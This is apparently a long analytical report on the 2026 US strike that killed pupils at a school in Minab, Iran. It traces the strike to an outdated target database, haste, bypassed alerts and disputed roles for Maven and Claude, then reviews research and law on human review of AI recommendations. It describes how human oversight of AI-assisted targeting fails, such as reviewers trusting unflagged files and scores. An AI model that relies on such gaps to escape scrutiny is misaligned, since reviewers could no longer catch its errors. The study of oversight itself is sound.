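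The best-documented death toll comes from Airwars (2026), whose researchers identified at least 157 of the dead by name and checked the names against independent sources. Those identified include 123 children aged 13 or younger. The prosecutor of Minab County gave a final toll of 156 in April: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. Iranian officials had initially reported at least 175 deaths, and state media 168. Those early numbers still circulate, which probably explains why Klare puts the toll above 170.

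The building had once been part of the naval base. Satellite pictures reviewed by The New York Times show that a fence went up between it and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016. Watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and someone painted a sports field on the asphalt and coloured the walls blue and pink. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building a military target, and officers at US Central Command used that data to produce the coordinates for the strike.

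### How the old label survived

ИноСМИ's *Обо всем знали* (2026), a Russian translation of a report by Bloomberg's Katrina Manson, describes an intelligence analyst who was studying possible future targets in Iran and noticed that part of the supposed base had become a school. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool, in 2019 according to one source. The tool was not connected to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. Other staff checked the site several times in later years without correcting the database.

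That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and people still update it by hand. At least two of the tools analysts use to annotate images have never been linked to it. A more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The problem was well known. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 to 20 years old.

Officials told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency had paid less attention to Iran's navy than to Iran's missiles, China or North Korea, so it was unlikely that anyone would catch up on the navy.

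Reviews by several offices amount to a single check if they all rely on the same entry. An officer at Central Command, a lawyer and a commander who each looked up the building would have found it listed as a naval facility. They would have been like Reviewer C, who checks the software's targets against the same faulty data the software used. The lawyer's reasoning could have been sound, because the file described the school as part of the base next door, which was a legitimate target.

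The no-strike list, a separate list of protected sites, should have given reviewers a second source. But Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date. The center had been updating it until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff.

Old imagery doesn't fully explain the mistake either. The targeting staff reportedly used images last updated seven years earlier, in about 2019. Commercial satellite images showed walls between the school and the base by 2017, and a football pitch and playground markings in 2018, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter's summary of a later Bloomberg investigation. If those dates are right, an image from 2019 would already have shown a school.

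The staff may never have opened the picture. They may have looked at it and seen a military compound because the database listed the site as one, which would be confirmation bias. Or their copy may have been too low in quality to show a playground. The published accounts don't give enough detail to tell which explanation is right.

### The rush to strike

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing The Washington Post, reports that hundreds of locations were added to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the attack. It is unclear whether the school was one of them.

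The software used to develop targets contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, according to a CNN report relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Three sources told CNN that senior officials had bypassed these warnings. Two of them cited "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

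If this is accurate, the commanders' mistake was closer to the opposite of automation bias, since they overrode a correct computer warning. How serious a lapse it was depends partly on how many targets carried the alert. If nearly every file had one, the alert would not have singled out the school, and commanders might have ignored it as doctors ignore repeated warnings about harmless drug combinations. Even so, that many alerts should have made them more cautious about the whole list.

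Re-verifying every target would probably have taken months. After relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, American intelligence agencies spent more than a year updating several thousand old North Korean targets. If "several thousand" means 3,000, they updated at most about eight a day. At that pace, checking 1,000 Iranian targets would have taken four months. By the last days of February, commanders' only realistic options were to postpone some of the strikes, drop them or accept the risk.

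Postponing a strike on a building is usually easier than postponing one on a vehicle that may drive away. There was still a reason to hurry, because the people and boats at a naval base can leave once a war has started. But a delay might have saved the children even if nobody had found the error. At 10:15 that morning, Iranian state media announced the closure of all schools, and Associated Press found that teachers were already calling parents to collect their children. The building would probably have been empty the next day.

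At least two other checks might have caught the mistake. One was vetting by the intelligence agencies, which American doctrine makes optional. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a new campaign, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is not publicly known whether it asked the agencies to vet them. If the agencies did vet the school, they would have needed newer images or the analyst's note to catch the mistake.

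The other check was a review by specialists in preventing civilian harm. Central Command's team of these specialists had shrunk from ten people to one, and Erfan reports that no such specialist looked at the Minab site before the strike. They might have found the school, because their job was to look for civilians rather than to confirm a military target. It is unclear whether even ten of them could have examined 1,000 targets in time.

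### What Maven did

Accounts conflict on whether AI put the school on the target list. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published by the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They thought the compound had probably come from a list that the United States had built over decades, because the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. But Klare writes that the school "had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision".

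Reports also differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model that works with Maven. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials told The New York Times that it did not directly create targets but helped to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti describes a still smaller role, scanning and summarising documents. "Suggesting a target" and "identifying a point of interest" could describe the same output, and the public accounts do not describe what officers saw on their screens.

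The old label could have led to the strike in any of these ways. A person compiling a list would have copied it from the database, software ranking naval facilities would have included the site, and a language model summarising the file would have repeated that the site was a base.

Software can also introduce errors that were not in the original data. In September 2026, CNN reported on a false intelligence report, produced with the help of AI, about a Chinese ship. In Minab, by contrast, the database was wrong before any AI system read it.

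Investigators found that Maven had helped cut the time staff needed to build and vet lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes, according to Erfan's summary. Some Central Command personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag out-of-date or inconsistent intelligence on the Minab site, but it did not.

This part of the case best fits automation bias, because staff may have taken the absence of a flag as a sign that the file was sound. But the reports do not say whether the people with this expectation handled the Minab file, or whether they would have checked it more carefully without Maven.

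One set of sources describes alerts that commanders ignored, and another describes a system that failed to raise any. Both can be true. The alerts may have appeared in a different program from the one the staff were using, or commanders may have dismissed them before the staff began their work. An alert that an entry is old is also much less specific than a flag that the building looks like a school.

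### Human error or too much trust in AI

Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti argued that AI would probably have avoided it. Software could have compared old and new satellite pictures, and even an internet search would have found the school. In September the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran also concluded that the school was "clearly identifiable", although the State Department dismissed its report as not credible.

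Albergotti's sources described a weakness in how the military used that software. In the last day or two before a strike, human reviewers looked over each target and could request a detailed computer comparison of the images if they noticed something odd. They therefore had to suspect a problem before requesting the analysis most likely to reveal one. In Minab, nothing in the database gave reviewers a reason to request the comparison.

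An earlier case supports the emphasis on people and databases. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had mistaken it for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The CIA had used outdated maps, and military planners assumed it had verified the site. The Minab strike could have happened in much the same way without AI.

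In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, published in Lawfare, Crootof (2026) also puts most of the responsibility on the process. She cites research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the incidents in Afghanistan that harmed civilians. But she thinks AI lets bad data do damage faster and on a larger scale, and encourages people to defer to a machine. Her main example of such deference is the Vincennes, which is a poor choice because the ship's system could not identify types of aircraft.

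The main evidence against AI is Bloomberg's September investigation, which cited officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. The officials listed over-reliance on AI as a cause alongside flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts, so Erfan's headline that the Pentagon "blames AI" overstates the finding. They had better access to the evidence than Albergotti's sources did in March, but they too were describing a document that nobody outside the government could read. Many later articles repeat Bloomberg's account, so they add little confirmation.

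An outdated database explains why the label was wrong, while haste and reliance on Maven may explain why nobody corrected it in the last few days.

| Step | Reported problem | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the database current | The school remained labelled as part of a base | Faulty data, which later reviewers shared |
| Recording the change in 2019 | The analyst's note went into an unconnected tool | Faulty data, which later reviewers shared |
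| Rechecking the site after 2019 | Nobody corrected the label | Shared data, possibly with confirmation bias |
| Responding to alerts about old intelligence | Commanders went ahead | Haste and acceptance of risk |
| Preparing the final list | Some staff expected Maven to flag bad data | Automation bias, if they checked less as a result |
| Adding the school to the target list | Accounts of AI's role conflict | Cannot be judged |
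| Vetting by the intelligence agencies | It is unclear whether this took place | Cannot be judged |

The record of earlier checks is the strongest evidence that the database mattered more. Staff looked at the site several times between 2019 and the war, presumably with much more than a few minutes available, and still left the label in place. Giving the same reviewers more time in February might therefore have changed nothing unless they also had newer pictures or access to the note.

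A person had entered the database label by hand, so officers who relied on it were trusting their colleagues as much as a machine, which was also not automation bias in the usual sense. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He added that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up this kind of error.

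Speed is the best argument for giving AI more of the blame. Without Maven, Central Command might have been unable to prepare 1,000 strikes for a single day and had to leave some targets for later, perhaps including a minor naval base that had never been a priority. In that case, AI could have contributed to the deaths even if it misidentified nothing and nobody trusted it too much.

### The unpublished inquiry

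An Air Force general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted the findings in April. In May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says that by October the investigation had been nearly complete for months, but Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would not be published until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. On 26 November O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released it. After an American drone strike killed 10 civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

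The delay may also have kept lessons from people who were still choosing targets. Cohen's sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what it had learned from interviews while strikes on Iran continued. It had also not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts examine all available intelligence about a strike. But an American official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that its findings needed further work because the failures went back years.

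Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software had been at fault. Since the strike, however, the company has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, check for reasons to disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers have missed.

These functions could have caught the mistake in Minab if they had been able to read the analyst's note, compare recent satellite pictures or check an ordinary online map. If they had searched only the official database, they would have found the site consistently but wrongly described as a naval base. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published figures on how many bad targets the new functions catch. Staff who know that Maven now looks for such problems may also have more reason to assume that a file without a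 flag is safe.

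## Measures meant to improve review

Palantir responded to the Minab strike by changing what Maven checks. Most other proposals would change what reviewers do, for example by making them decide before they see the advice, write down a reason or spend a minimum time on each case. The usual goal is to catch more wrong recommendations. Reviewers can do this just by becoming more suspicious of everything, but it is harder to do it without also rejecting more right ones.

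Suppose a reviewer rejects 40 percent of wrong targets and 10 percent of right ones. One measure gives the reviewer a recent picture of every site, and another tells the reviewer to be more careful. The table shows the results for a list of 100 targets, 10 of them wrong, if either measure raised the share of wrong targets rejected to 60 percent. The last column uses signal detection theory to calculate the result if the reviewer is no better than before at telling wrong targets from right ones.

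| | Before | Recent pictures | More suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets rejected (of 10) | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Right targets rejected (of 90) | 9 | 9 | 20 |
| Share of approved targets that is wrong | 6.9% | 4.7% | 5.4% |

The two measures look equally good only if false rejections are ignored. Extra suspicion is still worthwhile if a missed error is more than 5.5 times as bad as a false rejection, because it leads reviewers to reject 11 right targets for every 2 wrong ones. But asking reviewers to be stricter takes no extra time or money, so a measure that does should produce better results.

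### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers use the term "cognitive forcing" for measures that make people think before they can accept a recommendation. The best-known version hides the recommendation until reviewers have given their own answer, so they have to search the evidence without being influenced by the recommendation.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways of delaying an AI's suggestion. Its 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three-quarters of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it.

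| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced thinking recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong advice. It made no real difference to overall accuracy because people also made less use of right advice, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out. Judging from the totals, they rejected right advice about 33 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent when they saw the advice at once. On a list where 10 percent of the advice was wrong, forced thinking would be worthwhile if missing an error were at least about three times as bad as rejecting right advice.

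The three kinds of forced thinking did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over a delay. Participants found these designs more complex than immediate advice. They also tended to like and trust the system more when they had done badly on cases where its advice was wrong, so reviewers' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a design.

Later results are mixed. Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance among Swaroop's participants under time pressure, but it also slowed them down. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The measures failed particularly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help most.

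The kind of thinking a prompt asks for also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a deliberate error. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, and others to consider what would happen if a step changed. The assumptions group missed the fewest errors and the what-if group the most, but neither differed significantly from people who got no prompt. Participants nevertheless rated the what-if questions as more helpful.

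Deciding before seeing the software's recommendation also requires evidence that the reviewer can judge without the software, such as a drone picture of a vehicle. A reviewer who has only a fraud score and an empty file has no such evidence.

### Explanations

Showing reviewers why the software chose an answer is supposed to help them notice when its reasoning is poor. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this by asking groups of about 100 people to judge whether beer reviews were positive or negative. The AI was right 84 percent of the time and unaided people 82 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for those who also saw the words behind the answer highlighted.

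The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and law-school admission questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Suspicion does the reverse, leading reviewers to reject more right recommendations and catch more wrong ones. Accuracy was no higher even when an expert chose the phrases to highlight and included counter-evidence whenever the AI was unsure. Still, 70 percent of people given these explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its confidence.

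Book reviews were an exception. Explanations raised accuracy by 5 points when the AI was wrong about them, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes themselves.

Explanations help more when they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* summarises five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. The quotations in the default-judgment assistant may have helped for this reason. In a target file, a reviewer can check an outline around a turret at a glance, but not a claim such as "his movements resemble a courier's".

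*LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a news report on a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, shows that radiologists did best when a language model gave its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when the model listed several possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well. Perhaps individual steps were easier to check than a list.

More detail can also make reviewers approve more without detecting more, as may have happened in the Israeli experiment.

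### Stated confidence

Confidence scores are meant to help reviewers decide which recommendations to check most carefully. That works only if the software's errors have low scores, and Xu's results show that an AI can be as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. The raw scores in Bansal and colleagues' experiment were also unreliable, so the researchers adjusted them to match how often the AI was right. An army could adjust its own software's scores this way only if it found out which past targets had been wrong.

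The score can also come from other models. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained serious errors, inserted deliberately. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on the average judgment of three models from different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 percent confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9).

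This result combines cases with good and bad advice, so it doesn't show whether the physicians got better at telling the two apart or just became warier. The traffic light also gave them something close to a second opinion, as well as encouraging them to think. That is a strength, but only if the models make different mistakes. Three models that used the same target database would all have approved the school in Minab as a target.

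### A written reason

The clearest improvement comes from asking people to explain their decisions. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave 129 students at an American university eight AI suggestions each for improving a research proposal. Four were sound. The other four were flawed in one of these ways: an invented or misapplied theory, a recommendation of irrelevant data, a misreading of possible results or an unsuitable structure. Half of the students accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, and the other half also had to give a brief written reason each time.

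Students who wrote reasons rejected 59 percent of the flawed suggestions, compared with 35 percent for those who only clicked. They also rejected fewer of the sound suggestions, 14 percent compared with 19 percent, though that difference could be due to chance.

Requiring a separate click for each suggestion seems to have made little difference. Among students who had to do this, 31 percent accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 32 percent in a third group that had an "accept all" option. Among students who wrote reasons, 16 percent accepted all eight.

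Requiring reasons also slowed the work. Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, the median time for the eight decisions rose from about 120 seconds to 297, or about 22 more seconds per suggestion. At that rate, writing reasons for 1,000 targets would add about six hours of work, although a serious reason for a strike would take longer to write.

Many of the students' reasons were poor. Students wrote "worth adding" or repeated the AI's own argument, and some gave the same reason for every flawed suggestion. Only 14 of those who rejected the dubious theory said it was factually wrong. More objected that it was irrelevant or contradicted their argument, and they might have rejected a genuine theory for the same reason. Tao and colleagues also could not separate the effect of writing reasons from the effects of spending more time and of the hint that some suggestions might be bad.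 Half of the suggestions were flawed, a far higher share than students would normally see.

The students had to justify acceptances as well as rejections. If only rejections need a reason, the extra writing discourages rejection, much as Beck's participants rejected fewer figures when they had to type a correction. American commanders already face a similar requirement when they remove a target from a list.

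### Planted errors

Airports test their baggage screeners by adding X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to pictures of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether it was a test. With the tests, screeners see threat images more often, and airports can measure how many of the added images each screener finds.

Planted threat images measure screeners' performance reasonably well. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million tests of 728 screeners over four years. The airport had planted these images in the X-rays of 2.9 percent of bags. It also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners who did better on the planted images were more likely to catch the real items. But the planted threats were easier to find, so a screener who finds 90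 percent of them will probably miss more than 10 percent of real threats.

There is less evidence that planting errors makes people better at finding real ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a study of simulated and professional search problems, found that adding known cases did not improve sensitivity over having a second reader. Feedback on planted errors may mostly change how suspicious people are. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of identity checks, feedback shifted people's threshold for reporting a mismatch, but they still tended to miss rare fakes.

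Tests also fail when people can recognise them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate how realistic 600 test images were. The screeners judged 34 percent of the images unrealistic in some way, for example because a gun appeared to lie on top of a small purse. A screener could learn to look for such editing flaws instead of weapons.

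Errors that test reviewers well are hard to invent. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes putting 100 errors into psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The reviewers found the first set too easily, and making harder ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. For targets, an equivalent test might be a file with no recent photograph, to see whether the reviewer notices.

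### Training

Training can expose people to a machine's failures before they depend on it. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tried this with 24 people who used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated plant. Those who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely.

Telling people about failures takes less effort but is less dependable. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments on classifying tissue samples and concludes that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. But the students in Skitka's study often followed wrong instructions despite a warning, and those in Tao's study accepted many flawed suggestions despite a note that AI can make mistakes. AI training did not fully protect the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' earlier trial either.

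Feedback and money can improve review. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment with 450 people in which a 20-cent bonus and instant feedback raised the rejection of faulty advice from 20 to 42 percent. That figure alone does not show whether people also rejected more good advice. Reviewers of targets seldom get feedback.

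Teaching reviewers the subject may be a better way to help them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training*, beginners learned to recognise 14 categories of safe objects, which made them better at distinguishing bags with threats from bags without. Reviewers of targets could similarly learn what covered lorries, schools and clinics look like from above.

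### A second reviewer

Suppose two reviewers judge targets independently, each rejects 40 percent of wrong targets and 10 percent of right ones, and either can veto a target. Together they will reject 64 percent of the wrong targets and 19 percent of the right ones. This is slightly better than the "more suspicion" column in the first table, where reviewers reject fewer wrong targets and more right ones.

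A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, which is difficult to achieve. Suppose 10 recommended targets are wrong, 5 of them because of an outdated database that both reviewers use. Both reviewers miss those 5, and each independently catches 80 percent of the others. On average, one reviewer catches 4 wrong targets and two catch 4.8, so the second adds less than one. A second reviewer who checks a recent satellite picture instead of the database could find some of the 5 errors that the database caused.

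*Errors in visual search* draws a similar distinction. When objects were clearly visible, people's misses were almost random, so a second look should catch many of them. People missed faint objects more consistently, so having a second person check the same image may add little.

The two reviewers also should not see each other's answers, or the second may put in less effort, as Skitka's pairs apparently did. Full double review takes twice the staff time. Berger's simulated procedure needs a second person less often, but it cannot catch an error that the first person and the AI both make.

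### Minimum times and limits on volume

*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by ARI, an American advocacy group on AI policy, proposes a delay of at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to kill and the attack. The rule would exclude defences against incoming rockets and shells, and commanders could waive it. ARI admits that the delay could put American forces at a disadvantage against an enemy that has no such rule.

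The number comes mainly from studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers who had less than about three seconds could not form even a basic picture of the situation, and understanding kept improving up to about seven seconds. ARI's upper limit comes from research in which ten-second delays in updating positions made it harder to tell friend from foe. But that research concerns old data, not time to think, so it provides little evidence about how long a reviewer should wait.

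Noticing a hazard on the road is also much easier than checking whether a building is still a naval base. The checks reported from Gaza took 20 seconds, four times the proposed minimum, and still could not reveal most of the errors. ARI cites the Patriot shootdown of the Tornado as a decision made in under ten seconds, but the crew had about a minute and still made the mistake. A five-second minimum might stop someone from approving by reflex. It would add only 83 minutes of waiting for 1,000 targets, which is a small delay unless the decisions are urgent.

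In Buçinca's experiment, participants waited before they saw the AI's answer, which gave them time to form their own. ARI's wait would come after the reviewer had seen the answer, and the reviewer might spend it looking for evidence to support that answer.

Limiting the number of recommendations gives reviewers more time for each. Twenty reviewers who spend ten minutes per target can handle 960 in an eight-hour shift, so an army with that team could cap its list at 960. If the software drops its lowest-scoring candidates first, the remaining list should also contain a smaller share of errors. However, a cap also keeps some valid targets from reaching a reviewer. A cap based on reading time is too high if updating the evidence takes longer, as it did for the old North Korean targets.

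Shifts also need time limits. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss security research centre CASRA, cites a study in which airport screeners with a heavy workload began to miss more threats after ten minutes. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study usually changed position about every 20 minutes.

### Checking a live system

A manager can plant errors in a live system to estimate the share that reviewers catch, but should also plant recommendations known to be right. Otherwise, the manager cannot tell whether reviewers who catch more errors have better judgment or are just more suspicious. Buser and colleagues had this problem because the airport's system did not record usable data on false alarms. In military targeting, the software must also withdraw every planted target automatically, so that an approval can never lead to a strike.

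A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be between 36 and 81 percent. If the reviewer catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50 to 70 percent. A careful reviewer who judges 48 targets a shift, with 3 percent of them planted, would need about 70 shifts to see 100 planted errors, so managers will usually have to combine results for a whole team. Combining results fits the approach in *Covert Testing*, a page from the US airport screening agency, which uses tests mainly to find weaknesses in the system and replaces a test once officers learn to spot it.

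*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing people's and AI systems' judgment in science, suggests comparing ordinary review with review in which people are told to look for errors. If reviewers find the planted errors only when told to look, the problem is probably inattention. If they miss them both times, they may need better evidence or more knowledge.

Audits can find kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. Suppose the reviewer from the first table judges 1,000 targets and rejects 130, of which 40 were wrong. Auditing the rejections would show that the other 90 were mistaken, but would not uncover the 60 wrong targets among the 870 approvals. If the manager also rechecks a random 87 approvals, about 6 should turn out to be wrong. That implies about 60 wrong targets among all the approvals, so the reviewer caught about 40 percent of the wrong targets. The auditor needs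 newer or different evidence and should not know what the reviewer decided. For strikes, approvals have to be audited before the attack to save the people wrongly targeted.

The software can also record how long each decision took and which evidence the reviewer opened. Very short times are a warning sign. Students who accepted all eight suggestions without writing reasons took a median of 53 seconds, or less than 7 seconds per suggestion. But those who accepted all eight and wrote reasons took 123 seconds, about as long as students who were more selective but didn't write reasons. Setting a target for time per item may therefore slow approvals without improving them.

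## Legal duties of human review and how officials carry them out

Laws on automated decisions usually require an organisation to have a human reviewer. Some also require it to train the reviewer and give them the power to reject a recommendation. None of the main rules sets a minimum share of wrong recommendations that reviewers must catch, so an organisation can comply without knowing how many they do catch.

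### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. It covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, lending, welfare and policing. The consolidated text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on the output.

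The duties in Article 14 fall on the supplier rather than the reviewer. The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements do not guarantee good review, since warnings and training do not reliably stop people from following wrong advice. Article 14 also leaves out algorithm aversion, so a supplier might warn reviewers against trusting the machine when they already reject too many of its correct answers.

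The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces from a camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If both reviewers were as accurate as Howard and colleagues' volunteers who saw a "same person" verdict, and made independent mistakes, they would both accept about 6 percent of false matches but only about 52 percent of true ones. The rule makes sense where a false match is much worse than a missed one. However, EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users of face matching.

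None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but amendments that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. By October the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, so suppliers still had no official measure of effective oversight.

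The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it will not cover target lists.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, decisions that a law authorises and explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

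European regulators do not accept that an organisation can avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by adding an employee who approves whatever the software proposes. In their reading, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result and should consider all the relevant data.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it explained the method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its clients made the decisions. Without the court's ruling, neither company would have to explain the result, because SCHUFA would not have made the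 decision and the lender would not know how the score worked.

The CJEU relied on a German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was low. A high agreement rate can therefore have legal consequences, although it is a poor guide to the quality of review. The applicant needs an explanation both when the bank's staff are careless and when the score is accurate. The CJEU did not specify how often a lender has to follow a score before the rule applies. Its reasoning also depended on two separate companies being involved, so it is less clear how far it extends to an agency whose officials review the agency's own scores.

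### Duties before an attack

The law of war contains the legal duty closest to reviewing a target list. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. This duty applies whether software or an analyst recommended the target. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own law-of-war manual also requires precautions.

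How much review the law requires depends largely on what is feasible. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, worry that fast, software-driven campaigns will change what armies regard as reasonable, until a few seconds of review per target seems to be the most anyone could manage. But a commander who chose the pace can also slow it down, at least when the target is a building.

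Agencies can also fail to follow their internal rules. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who said in a documentary that the agency was supposed to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. By his account, staff repeatedly warned that records had gone unreviewed for years, but their leaders considered the records adequately maintained. If he is right, the entry for the school in Minab may have been outdated because the agency neglected this rule.

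*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) argues that existing law already requires meaningful human control over decision-support systems, and that states should make this requirement explicit in a treaty or in their military manuals. It also argues that Israel broke the law by using Lavender while knowing that about 10 percent of the system's identifications were wrong. The error rate alone cannot settle whether Israel broke the law, because every method of choosing targets makes some mistakes. The stronger argument is that officers reportedly approved names without looking at the intelligence when it was feasible to do so.

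### American policy and the international texts

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the department first issued it in 2012 and updated it in January 2023. The 2023 version requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target.

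Adding a reviewer changes how the directive classifies a weapon. Autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons, in which an operator selects the targets, are exempt, even if software finds and prioritises those targets. A developer can therefore avoid these approvals by including an operator, even one who can check very little. Targeting software that is not part of a weapon fits the directive poorly. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system.

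In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and urged the Pentagon to use it to tighten the definitions. Senator Ruben Gallego was more worried about haste, and his letter to the defense secretary asked what would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026).

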